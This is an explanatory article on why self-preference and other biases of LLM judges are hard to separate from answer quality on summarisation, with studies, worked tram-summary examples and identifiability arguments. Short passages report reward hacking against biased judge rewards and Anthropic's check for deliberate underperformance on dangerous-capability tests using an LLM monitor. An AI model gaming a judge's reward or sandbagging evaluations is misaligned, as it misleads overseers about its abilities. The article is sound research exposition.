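# Why judge bias is hard to measure on subjective tasks such as summarisation

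## What an LLM judge is and what counts as judge bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models, but sometimes from the judge itself. Researchers turned to LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a program that checks answers against a key doesn't work for tasks such as summarising an article or giving advice. Judge bias is a systematic tendency to favour some answers for a reason other than their quality. Much of the worry concerns judges that favour their own answers. This bias is very hard to establish on a subjective task such as summarisation, because a judge that picks its own summary may be biased or may have correctly picked the better one.

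### From prompt to win rate

Much of current practice comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Their standard prompt contains a user's question and two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". They instruct the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short comparison, and finish with a fixed marker for A, B or a tie. They also instruct it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but this did not fully prevent bias. Saying that a judge "prefers" an answer means only that its output favours that answer.

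The judge can also score one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. This takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models, since six models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. But single scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Either format can also include a correct solution for the judge to consult, if one exists.

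A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers that model's answer. If a judge compares two models' summaries of 200 articles and picks the first model's summary 120 times, that model's win rate is 60%. Some researchers drop ties from the count and others score them as half a win, so win rates from different studies are not always comparable.

A written verdict throws away information. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Write $q(A)$ and $q(B)$ for the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict is due. A formula that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives for YES and NO verdicts carries over directly:

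$$p(A) = \frac{q(A)}{q(A) + q(B)}$$

With $q(A) = 0.54$ and $q(B) = 0.36$, the preference for A is 0.6. The written verdict would be "A" whether the preference were 0.6 or 0.99. Probabilities can also be used to average scores. Suppose one summary gets a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.4, while another gets a 6 with 0.4, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.3 and 6.7. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the average and the most likely token against human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

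Token probabilities are useful for studying bias because they can reveal a slight lean that a one-letter verdict hides. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict token mostly repeats a decision that the reasoning has already fixed. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the probability of the verdict token never fell below 0.99998 across 279 responses. Reading the first token instead, before any reasoning, can also mislead. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three small Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When a verdict was taken from the first token anyway on those pairs, it reversed with the order of the answers 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge wrote its response out, so some of the apparent bias came from the method of reading. AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark for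 chat models, uses this kind of readout, computing its headline win rate from the probabilities of a single token.

Evaluators also can't always access a judge's token probabilities. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that it read the grades of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 from next-token probabilities but had to take the grades of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the written output. As a result, it could not perfectly calibrate the two graders' confidence thresholds against each other.

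### Why a biased judge matters

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says LLM judges are used for benchmarking, reward modelling, self-refinement and oversight of AI systems, among other uses. On a benchmark, a judge biased towards its own answers raises its own model's ranking, and perhaps the rankings of models that write like it.

The harm from a biased judge can spread through training. Developers use a judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise, and training can push up the bias term as readily as the true reward. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance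 (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a strict LLM judge supplying the reward. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was given new questions about former-state capitals it had known, and it refused to answer 98% of them. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers also made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

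Developers also use LLM judges to monitor other models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of how it checked whether that model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher then read the ones it flagged. A more lenient grader would have flagged fewer transcripts for the researcher to read.

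### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers test for it with an order swap, showing the judge the same two answers again in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers from a single model, GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders in only 24% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4 was consistent in 65%.

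Those judges are long out of date, and current judges vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. This measure can understate how inconsistent a judge is, because reversals towards the first answer and reversals towards the second cancel out. Counting every inconsistent pair makes judges look worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistency rates between 25% and 76% in three judges.

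Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour longer answers whether or not the extra words add anything. Zheng and colleagues tested for it using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals. The padding only repeats the list, so a judge that prefers the padded answer has made a mistake. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 made this mistake 91% of the time, and GPT-4 made it 9% of the time.

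More recent studies of length have found different results. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on the chat questions of MT-Bench, using one set of instructions, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of them (below 0.011). *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, which are trained specifically to output a quality score, penalise long answers and at times rank a short wrong answer above a correct one. On summaries, longer answers still win more often. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of science news, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. (Swapping the order also reversed up to 53% of one judge's verdicts when the summaries had similar lengths.) The 74% figure does not by itself measure bias, because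 a summary with a dozen more words may contain one more fact from the article, and a fair judge might then prefer it too.

A judge shows self-preference when it chooses its own answers over those of others. The usual definitions do not separate justified preference from bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, defines position bias as favouring a response for its order "rather than its quality", but defines self-preference as favouring one's own outputs, with no such condition. A judge whose answers are better should choose them often, so it helps to use "self-preference" for the behaviour and "self-preference bias" only for the part that the quality of the answers does not justify.

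*Judging the Judges* (2026) scores every bias as the probability that the judge chooses the answer the bias would favour, minus the probability that it chooses the other. It uses pairs of answers for which the right verdict is supposed to be a tie. In the position bias test the two answers are identical, so a tie is clearly right. In the self-preference test the answers come from different models, and the paper assumes that they deserve a tie. If the judge's own answers are somewhat better, a judge that correctly prefers them will be scored as biased.

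### A sum and two summaries

Ground truth is a standard, independent of the judge, that settles which answer is correct or better. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two assistants had to find the total price of five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45, which is \$280. One answered \$115 and the other \$295. GPT-4, as judge, declared \$295 correct, though it reached \$280 when asked to solve the problem alone. We can tell that the verdict is wrong without knowing who wrote which answer. We could also count how often a judge endorsed its own wrong totals over other models' right ones.

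Suppose a judge compares two summaries of a news article about a city council that has approved a tram line. One gives the cost and the opening date, and the other gives the route and the residents' objections. Both are accurate and equally long. The judge wrote the first one and picks it. Unlike in the \$280 example, there is no correct answer to look up, and asking people may not produce one, since they often disagree about summaries. The judge may have favoured the first summary because its phrasing was familiar, or because it gave the cost more weight than the route, which is a reasonable view of what readers need.

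When a judge compares its own summary with a rival's, authorship and quality are confounded. The two summaries have different authors and may also differ in quality, so the judge's preference cannot be credited to either cause. A judge that prefers its own summaries 70% of the time could be fair and write better summaries, or it could be biased and write equally good ones.

### The problem as Zheng and colleagues left it in 2023

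Zheng and colleagues ran into this difficulty early, when they looked for what they called "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. They used MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions. Six models answered the questions, and both LLM judges and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The humans cast about 3,000 votes. If a judge favours its own answers, it should give them a higher win rate than the humans do.

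GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some models other than themselves, as would be expected if their taste simply differed from that of the graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of the votes without ties, compared with 81% agreement between one human and another, but the remaining disagreements could still fall disproportionately on pairs that included GPT-4's own answers. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the researchers wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

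They also explained why a controlled experiment would be difficult. It would have to change who wrote an answer, or who seems to have written it, without changing the answer's quality. Position is easy to test this way because swapping two answers alters neither of them, and padding an answer comes close to doing the same for length. The obvious way to test authorship is to rewrite one model's answer in the style of another, but they noted that this is hard to do without changing the answer's quality. A summary consists only of its wording and its choice of facts, so a rewrite that removes the traces of its author may also make it worse or better. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still described the question as largely unanswered. They attributed this to earlier studies' reliance on tasks such as dialogue and summarisation, where no objective criterion separates quality from bias.

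## When either of two summaries can be defended

Researchers often call summarisation a subjective task. "Subjective" can refer to four different situations, and a judge's verdict can be right or wrong in only some of them.

- No fact settles which summary is better. The article, the summaries and the instructions leave the question open, so a careful rater with unlimited time could defend either choice.
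- A fact settles the question but is costly to find. If the better summary is the one that helps readers make better decisions, an experiment with readers could identify it, but few evaluators will pay for one.
- Raters make mistakes. Someone skims the article and misses a wrong date.
- Raters weigh the same criteria differently. Two people agree that one summary is shorter and the other contains more facts, but disagree about which matters more.

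If 60 of 100 raters prefer one summary and 40 prefer the other, they could be split because nobody has established the relevant fact, because some raters made mistakes, or because they weigh the criteria differently. When a fact determines which summary is better, a judge that picks the other one has made an error, even if nobody has checked yet. More time and better checking can also reduce raters' mistakes, but they don't help when raters weigh the criteria differently. Each rater may have a clear answer for their own purposes, but unless the instructions specify whose purposes count, no fact settles which summary is better overall.

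### One article, two summaries

Take the article about the tram line again. A brief summary might read:

> The city council has approved a £310 million tram line from the railway station to the hospital. It should open in 2031.

A fuller one might read:

> The city council voted 14 to 9 on Tuesday to approve a £310 million tram line from the railway station to the hospital. The national government will pay 60% of the cost, and the line should open in 2031. Residents of Mill Road object that construction will remove 40 trees and most of their parking, and the council will decide on compensation in March.

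Suppose both summaries are accurate and everyone agrees on the following scores, from 1 to 5. Informativeness measures how much of the article's important content a summary contains, and faithfulness measures whether the article supports everything the summary says.

| Criterion | Brief summary | Fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 3 | 5 |
| Concision | 5 | 3 |
| Faithfulness | 5 | 5 |
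| Fluency | 5 | 5 |

To get one overall score, a rater has to weight the criteria. An editor choosing text for a phone alert might give concision 0.4, faithfulness 0.3, informativeness 0.2 and fluency 0.1. The brief summary then scores 4.6 and the fuller one 4.2. A resident deciding whether to attend the March meeting might swap two of those weights, giving informativeness 0.4 and concision 0.2. Now the fuller summary scores 4.6 and the brief one 4.2. Because the summaries tie on faithfulness and fluency, the difference between them depends only on the other two weights:

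$$S_{\text{fuller}} - S_{\text{brief}} = 2\,(w_{\text{informativeness}} - w_{\text{concision}})$$

The editor and the resident both read the texts correctly and agree on every score in the table, but they rank the summaries in opposite orders. Someone who weights all four criteria equally gets a tie.

Now suppose the fuller summary gives the opening date as 2029, and its faithfulness score falls from 5 to 2. The difference becomes

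$$S_{\text{fuller}} - S_{\text{brief}} = 2\,(w_{\text{informativeness}} - w_{\text{concision}}) - 3\,w_{\text{faithfulness}}$$

With the resident's weights, the fuller summary drops to 3.7, below the brief one's 4.2. If the resident keeps concision at 0.2 and fluency at 0.1, the fuller summary scores higher only if informativeness is weighted above 0.5 and faithfulness below 0.2. The resident might still defend those weights, since the trees and the parking matter more to them than the opening date. But a preference can't be defended when the only weights that support it defeat the purpose of the summary. If the fuller summary said that the council had rejected the tram line, for example, it would mislead both the editor and the resident about the main event, and no extra detail would make up for that.

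A rater who prefers a summary because they missed a factual error in it has made a mistake, however reasonably they weigh the criteria. One part of a summary's quality, its factual accuracy, therefore has a ground truth, and evaluators can check each claim against the article.

Real raters' preferences also depend on what the summary is for. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) hired people to rank three models' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles under several instructions. When the annotators ranked them by overall preference, the open model StableLM beat GPT-4 on only 21% of articles. When they ranked the same summaries by how well each captured the main details, StableLM won on 76%. StableLM beat the third model, FlanT5, on 54% of articles by overall preference, but FlanT5 won on 53% when the annotators imagined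 they were monitoring the news for important world events. With 100 articles, this smaller reversal could be chance.

### How far people agree about summaries

Most studies of agreement report Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were assigned to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

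People agree very little on which of two summaries they prefer. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, gave six annotators the same 100 pairs of summaries. Each pair had one summary by a freelance writer and one by Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model. The annotators did not know which was which, and could call a pair equally good. Both kinds of summary averaged just over 50 words, so length could not explain much. Agreement (alpha) was 0.32 on which summary contained more facts and 0.07 on overall preference.

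Even the 0.32 may overstate agreement, because the researchers had rejected applicants whose answers on informativeness differed significantly from their own. They attributed the low agreement on overall preference to taste, reporting that each annotator had a "varying and stable preference" for either the writers or the model. One annotator, who had also written summaries for the study, wrote mostly in their own words but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied much more from the articles. That figure alone could be due to chance, but it suggests that people may not judge summaries by the standards they follow when writing them.

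Narrower questions can produce more agreement. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.59 among three annotators who rated the relevance of summaries of long documents. The annotators counted how many of the main ideas in a reference summary appeared in each generated summary. The author of the reference summary had already decided which ideas were important, so the annotators did not have to.

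A summary's score can depend heavily on who wrote the model summary it is compared with, and on who judges it. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a series of summarisation contests in which judges estimated how much of a human-written model summary each system's summary covered. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) reports how scores changed when the judge or the model summary changed. For 20 sets of news documents, one judge scored the same system summaries against model summaries by two different people. Scores for the 50-word summaries differed by 48% on average. In a later test on six document sets, three judges used the same model summary, and the gap between their highest and lowest scores was also 48%. When both the judge and the model summary varied, the gap was 69%.

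Two competent people can summarise the same documents very differently. In one case, two retired information analysts followed the same instructions to write model summaries of documents about crashes of US military aircraft. One wrote that such crashes are more common than people suspect, that the press covers mainly the serious ones, and that investigations always follow. The other listed the aircraft lost by year and type. Neither summary is obviously wrong about what matters in the documents.

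Other disagreements are plainly mistakes. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built *SummEval*, a widely used collection of rated summaries, by having five crowd workers and three experts rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. One article described a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. In one garbled summary, the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 for consistency. The crowd workers gave it 3.4, almost as high as the 3.8 they gave an accurate summary of the same article. Across the whole collection, the crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

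The experts also disagreed with one another at first, with an alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. In a second round they re-examined scores that were more than two points apart, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise must come from corrected mistakes, but some may come from deference, because the experts could see each other's scores in the second round. Relevance and coherence remained the most disputed criteria, which fits the idea that people make errors and also disagree about what is important in an article.

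To separate mistakes from differences in taste, a study can compare raters with themselves. Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) did this in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, using data from a later series of contests. Teams could enter two versions of a system, which sometimes produced identical summaries. The same assessor then scored the same text twice, usually with other summaries in between. In 2011, with about 60 such pairs for each of seven assessors, alpha ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability and from 0.49 to 0.93 for responsiveness, a broad score for how well a summary meets the reader's need. It was at least 0.87 for a score based on counting specific pieces of content. Because each assessor was compared only with themselves, differences in taste between people cannot explain these inconsistencies. Some assessors were therefore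 quite unreliable on the broader scores, and low agreement between two people does not by itself show that their tastes differ.

Studies of chatbot answers have found similar problems. Feng and colleagues cite figures showing that people agreed with each other 66% of the time on one dataset and 63% on MT-Bench. (The 81% that Zheng and colleagues reported for MT-Bench excludes ties.) Feng and colleagues also tested people's consistency by presenting pairs of answers in both orders. On complex tasks, the two verdicts did not match for about a third of pairs.

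### When one rater would accept both answers

An assessor who gives the same summary a 3 and later a 4 may consider both scores reasonable, so neither is necessarily a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when an item lacks context that a rater needs, or when the instructions do not fully define the quality being rated. For example, the question "Which summary is better?" does not specify a purpose. A rater who considers both the editor's and the resident's purposes might accept either tram summary.

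Most evaluations use forced choice, in which the rater must give exactly one answer. Guerdan and colleagues contrast this with asking for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. The tram summaries have three possible response sets: only the brief summary, only the fuller one, or both.

Suppose 100 raters have to choose one summary, and 60 choose the fuller one. Perhaps 60 of them find only the fuller summary acceptable and 40 find only the brief one acceptable. Or perhaps 80 would accept either, and half of those picked the fuller summary when forced, while the other 20 would accept only the fuller one. The count is 60 to 40 in both cases. In general, if a share $a$ of raters accept only the fuller summary, a share $c$ accept both, and those who accept both pick the fuller one with probability $r$, then the fuller summary's share of the votes is

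$$a + rc$$

The vote gives one number, but there are three unknowns. Even if $r$ is known to be one half, a result of 60% is compatible with any value of $c$ from 0 to 0.8. More raters would measure the 60% more precisely, but even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow that range, so $c$ is not statistically identified.

Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Forced choices show how common each response set is only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that raters have instructions for what to do when more than one answer seems right. For a pairwise comparison, evaluators can add a tie option and instruct raters to use it whenever either answer is defensible. The number of ties then gives $c$ directly.

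Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often its verdicts match those of most human raters. Forced choice makes this measure misleading when either summary is acceptable. Suppose every rater would accept either summary in each of 100 pairs, but most pick the fuller one when forced. A judge that also rates both acceptable but picks the briefer one when forced would score 0% agreement with the majority. Another that rates both acceptable but picks the fuller one would score 100%, even though the two judges differ only in how they break ties.

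Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including SummEval's four criteria, such as fluency and relevance. They ran each model ten times per item in both formats. The models differed widely in how they handled indeterminate items. On SummEval fluency, when a model gave an unfavourable rating, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted a favourable one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. As a result, choosing a judge by the usual agreement scores often meant choosing the wrong one. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. Scored against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. On SummEval fluency, relying on one common forced-choice measure would have meant choosing GPT-3.5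 Turbo over the best judge, adding 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

These figures depend on simulated human response sets. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed various rates at which people would have accepted a second answer, based on the rates they had measured in the models. The experiment therefore does not show how often real raters of summaries would accept both answers. The proof does not depend on the assumed rates, and it implies that the real rate cannot be worked out from the existing labels.

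A tie option also helps with LLM judges. In their study of science news summaries, Zarei and colleagues kept the summaries to similar lengths, let the judges answer "Equal", and instructed them to reflect on each criterion separately. Together, these measures reduced the disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. This is consistent with judges choosing by position when they must pick between summaries they cannot tell apart, although greater consistency does not necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

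### What an average of many raters settles

Individual raters may not matter much if an evaluator averages over many of them, and several of the same studies support this. Harman and Over found that the ranking of systems stayed fairly stable when they averaged over many documents, despite the large gaps between individual scores. The 2003 contest had four combinations of judge and model summary, and the systems' scores under any two of them correlated at between 0.79 and 0.90. The judges differed in strictness, but the analysis detected no tendency for particular judges to favour particular systems. When Owczarzak and colleagues recalculated the 2011 ranking without the two least consistent assessors, its correlation with the original stayed above 0.94. Shaib and colleagues found that 50 articles were enough to tell which of two models their annotators preferred.

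So averages can measure something stable about summarisation systems. They work best when raters make different mistakes that cancel out, but they don't correct mistakes that most raters share. Five crowd workers gave the summary with the manhole cover error an average of 3.4, and a hundred similar workers would probably have given it about the same average.

Differences in weighting do not cancel out either. Suppose 70 of 100 raters share the resident's weights for the two accurate tram summaries and 30 share the editor's. The fuller summary gets 70% of the votes and an average score of 4.48, against 4.32 for the brief one. The standard error of the 70% is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 raters and about 0.5 with 10,000. The larger sample gives a better estimate of how many people share the resident's priorities, but it is not evidence that the other 30% have misjudged anything. They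 would still prefer the brief summary after rereading the article. If the evaluator recruited from people who subscribe to phone alerts, and 70% of those shared the editor's weights, the brief summary would win by the same margin.

An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators preferred the writers' summaries and the model's equally often overall, but the researchers reported marked differences between individual annotators. An even split can mean that annotators see no difference in quality, or that they see a clear one and disagree about which summary is better.

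Suppose 70% of raters prefer the longer of two summaries and 30% prefer the brief one. If a newspaper wants to know which summary most of its subscribers would choose, a representative vote gives the right answer, and a judge that predicts the brief summary is wrong. But an LLM judge usually gets a vaguer instruction, such as to choose the better summary. If it picks the brief one, it disagrees with most raters, yet the vote cannot show that the other 30% chose badly. Studies that measure bias against human ratings therefore need a reason to treat the weight the majority gives to qualities such as brevity as correct.

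## The argument that a preference cannot be split into quality and bias

Even if every summary has one true quality, a judge's verdicts can't show how biased the judge is when nobody has measured that quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of judging that makes the reason clear.

### Quality plus bias

Take two language models, A and B, that answer the same instruction, and let A also be the judge. In the model, A's score for an answer $r$ is

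$$S_A(r) = Q(r) + b_A(r)$$

where $Q(r)$ is the answer's true quality and $b_A(r)$ is whatever A adds for any other reason. Assume that A adds something only to its own answer. Then the probability that A prefers its own answer is

$$\sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\delta$ is the quality gap (the quality of A's answer minus that of B's) and $b$ is A's bias. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 2 becomes 88%.

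Running this backwards, a win rate $w$ gives a sum of $\ln(w/(1-w))$. If a judge prefers its own summaries 70% of the time, the sum is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Any two numbers that add up to 0.85 fit equally well:

| Quality gap | Bias | Win rate from an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 50% |
| −0.50 | 1.35 | 38% |
| 1.35 | −0.50 | 79% |

In the fourth row, the judge writes worse summaries than its rival, but a strong bias towards its own summaries hides this. In the last row, the judge is biased against its own summaries but still picks them 70% of the time.

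More comparisons only make the estimate of the sum more precise. With 100 comparisons, a 95% interval for the sum runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.80 to 0.89. All five rows have the same sum, so they explain the data equally well however narrow the interval gets. The sum is identified, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine its value, but the bias is not.

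Comparing A's summaries with those of more rivals doesn't help either, as long as A is the only judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for any fixed feature of an answer, such as wordiness or having been written by the judge's own model family. If you add some amount to the quality of every answer with the feature and subtract the same amount from the judge's bias towards it, every predicted win rate stays the same. They also tested this on real verdicts from four judges, using wordiness as the feature. For each possible size of the bias, they re-estimated the answers' qualities and measured how well the statistical model fitted the verdicts. In all 48 sets of answers, the fit was the same to four decimal places whatever the size of the bias, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

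Software that "debiases" a judge will return a number anyway, because it usually assumes (as a prior) that large values are unlikely. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that this prior alone determines how the preference is split between quality and bias. In effect, it attributes to bias whatever part of the judge's preference goes along with the feature, which is right when the feature is unrelated to quality. In one test, they added elaborate wording to answers regardless of their correctness. Correcting for it raised the share of the truly best answers that Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts placed in the top five from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, though, people also gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length lowered the equivalent share from 52% to 43%. A correction for self-preference would similarly assume that the judge's own answers are no better than anyone else's.

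*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) warns that more comparisons only narrow the interval around a biased estimate. It proposes adding a term for each judge's affinity for each model. Using GPT-4's verdicts and scores on MT-Bench, the paper estimates that GPT-4 favours models from its own provider by 0.411, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. But if GPT-4 is the only judge, we can't tell from its verdicts whether it favours OpenAI's models or correctly rates them higher. The 0.411 then probably depends on the fitting procedure's penalty on large values.

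Reading a 70% win rate as a sum of 0.85 is also a simplification. In their experiments, Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers and counted the answer with the higher average as the winner. If the sum were 0.85 on every pair, the win rate would be 100%. A 70% win rate means that the sum was above zero on 70% of the pairs. The researchers treat such win rates as an approximation to the average probability, which is most accurate when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The argument still holds, because the verdict on each pair depends only on the sum.

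### The premises and the designs that deny them

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A verdict reveals only the sum of the quality gap and the bias.
2. Nothing independent of the judges measures the quality gap.
3. Nobody can change an answer's authorship or style while its quality stays fixed.

If all three hold, one judge's verdicts can't show how much of its preference is bias. Most research on the subject is designed to make one of them false, which requires a new assumption.

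| Research design | Premise denied | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Use tasks with checkable answers | Nothing independent measures quality | The judge behaves the same way on summaries |
| Use people or other models as the reference | Nothing independent measures quality | The reference is right about quality |
| Compare answers of matched quality | Nothing independent measures quality | The matching is accurate |
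| Change the order, the author label or the wording | Authorship or style can't change alone | The change leaves quality as it was |
| Look at the judge's internal activity | The verdict reveals only the sum | Researchers can tell which internal signal is bias |

Chen, Wang and colleagues themselves use a panel of other models as the reference.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that denying the third premise can make the bias identifiable. They had judges compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, the verdict depends only on the judge's taste for elaboration, plus any position bias. They analysed the same verdicts with and without the assumption that two versions of the same content share one quality. The bias was identified only with this assumption, and larger sets of answers then gave more evidence about it. The assumption is plausible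 for factual answers padded with empty phrases, but much less so for summaries, because a summary that needs more words to convey the same facts is less concise and arguably worse.

Changing only a label avoids this problem. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three judges to score the same documents under file names that credited different authors, so the quality of the text couldn't have changed. But this only tests how a judge responds to being told who wrote a text, and a judge might ignore the label and still favour text that reads like its own.

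One way to challenge the first premise is to look inside the judge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports a direction in a judge's internal activations along which bias concentrates. But it defines bias as a change in score when only irrelevant surface features change, so finding that direction required pairs of texts that differ only in those features. Without such pairs, a signal that rises whenever a judge reads its own summaries could just as well reflect their quality.

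Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion can also fail when there is more than one judge. Each verdict still reveals only the sum of the quality gap and that judge's bias, but the quality gap is the same for every judge, so comparing judges might cancel it out.

### Two models judging each other

Suppose A and B each judge the same pairs of answers, one by A and one by B. Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the sums calculated from the win rates that A and B give to A's answers. B's bias works against A's answers, so

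$$u_A = \delta + b_A, \qquad u_B = \delta - b_B, \qquad u_A - u_B = b_A + b_B$$

Subtracting removes the quality gap but leaves the sum of the two biases. Raising $b_A$ and lowering both $b_B$ and $\delta$ by the same amount does not change the predicted verdicts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's gemma-2-9b-it judge each other's answers to 500 general instructions. Llama's answers won 61% of the time when Llama judged and 34% when gemma judged. Treating these as average probabilities, the sums are 0.45 and −0.66, so the two biases add up to 1.11. At least three stories fit:

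- Llama has all the bias, and gemma is a fair judge. Llama's answers really are worse and deserve to win 34% of the time.
- Gemma has all the bias, and Llama's answers deserve their 61%.
- Each model has a bias of about 0.55, and Llama's answers deserve to win about 47% of the time.

(The panel of other models gave Llama 48.6%, which favours the last story if the panel is itself unbiased.)

If neither model is biased against itself, the two win rates imply that an unbiased judge would give Llama between 34% and 61%, and that at least one of the two biases is 0.55 or more. The limits are tighter when the two judges give similar win rates. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct won 50% when it judged and 47.7% when its rival Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged, so those two biases add up to only 0.09. If neither of these models is biased against itself, neither bias can exceed 0.09.

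All of this assumes that a biased judge favours answers because they are its own. Suppose that Llama gives more weight to detail and Gemma to brevity, and that each writes the way it judges. Each would then prefer its own answers even if neither favoured them for being its own, and the gap between their verdicts would look the same.

### What a third judge adds

If the only bias is that judges favour their own answers, adding a third model, C, allows each judge's bias to be identified. C wrote neither answer in a comparison between A and B, so its verdicts measure their quality gap. If C gives Llama a 45% win rate against gemma, the gap is −0.20, Llama's bias is 0.65 and gemma's is 0.46. The same method works for other pairs.

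Several studies use a version of this idea, comparing how a judge treats its own answer with how other judges treat the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight judges favoured their own. A good answer gets high ranks from every judge, so its quality cancels out of the difference.

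The other judges' biases don't cancel completely. When they move their own answers up, they push this one down. If each of $J$ judges lifts its own answer by $s$ positions and they otherwise agree, the measured difference is

$$s + \frac{s}{J-1} = s\,\frac{J}{J-1}$$

With eight judges, a difference of 1.22 would mean that each lifts its own answer by about 1.07 positions. If there were only two judges, half of the difference would come from the rival lifting its own answer, so two models can't settle the matter.

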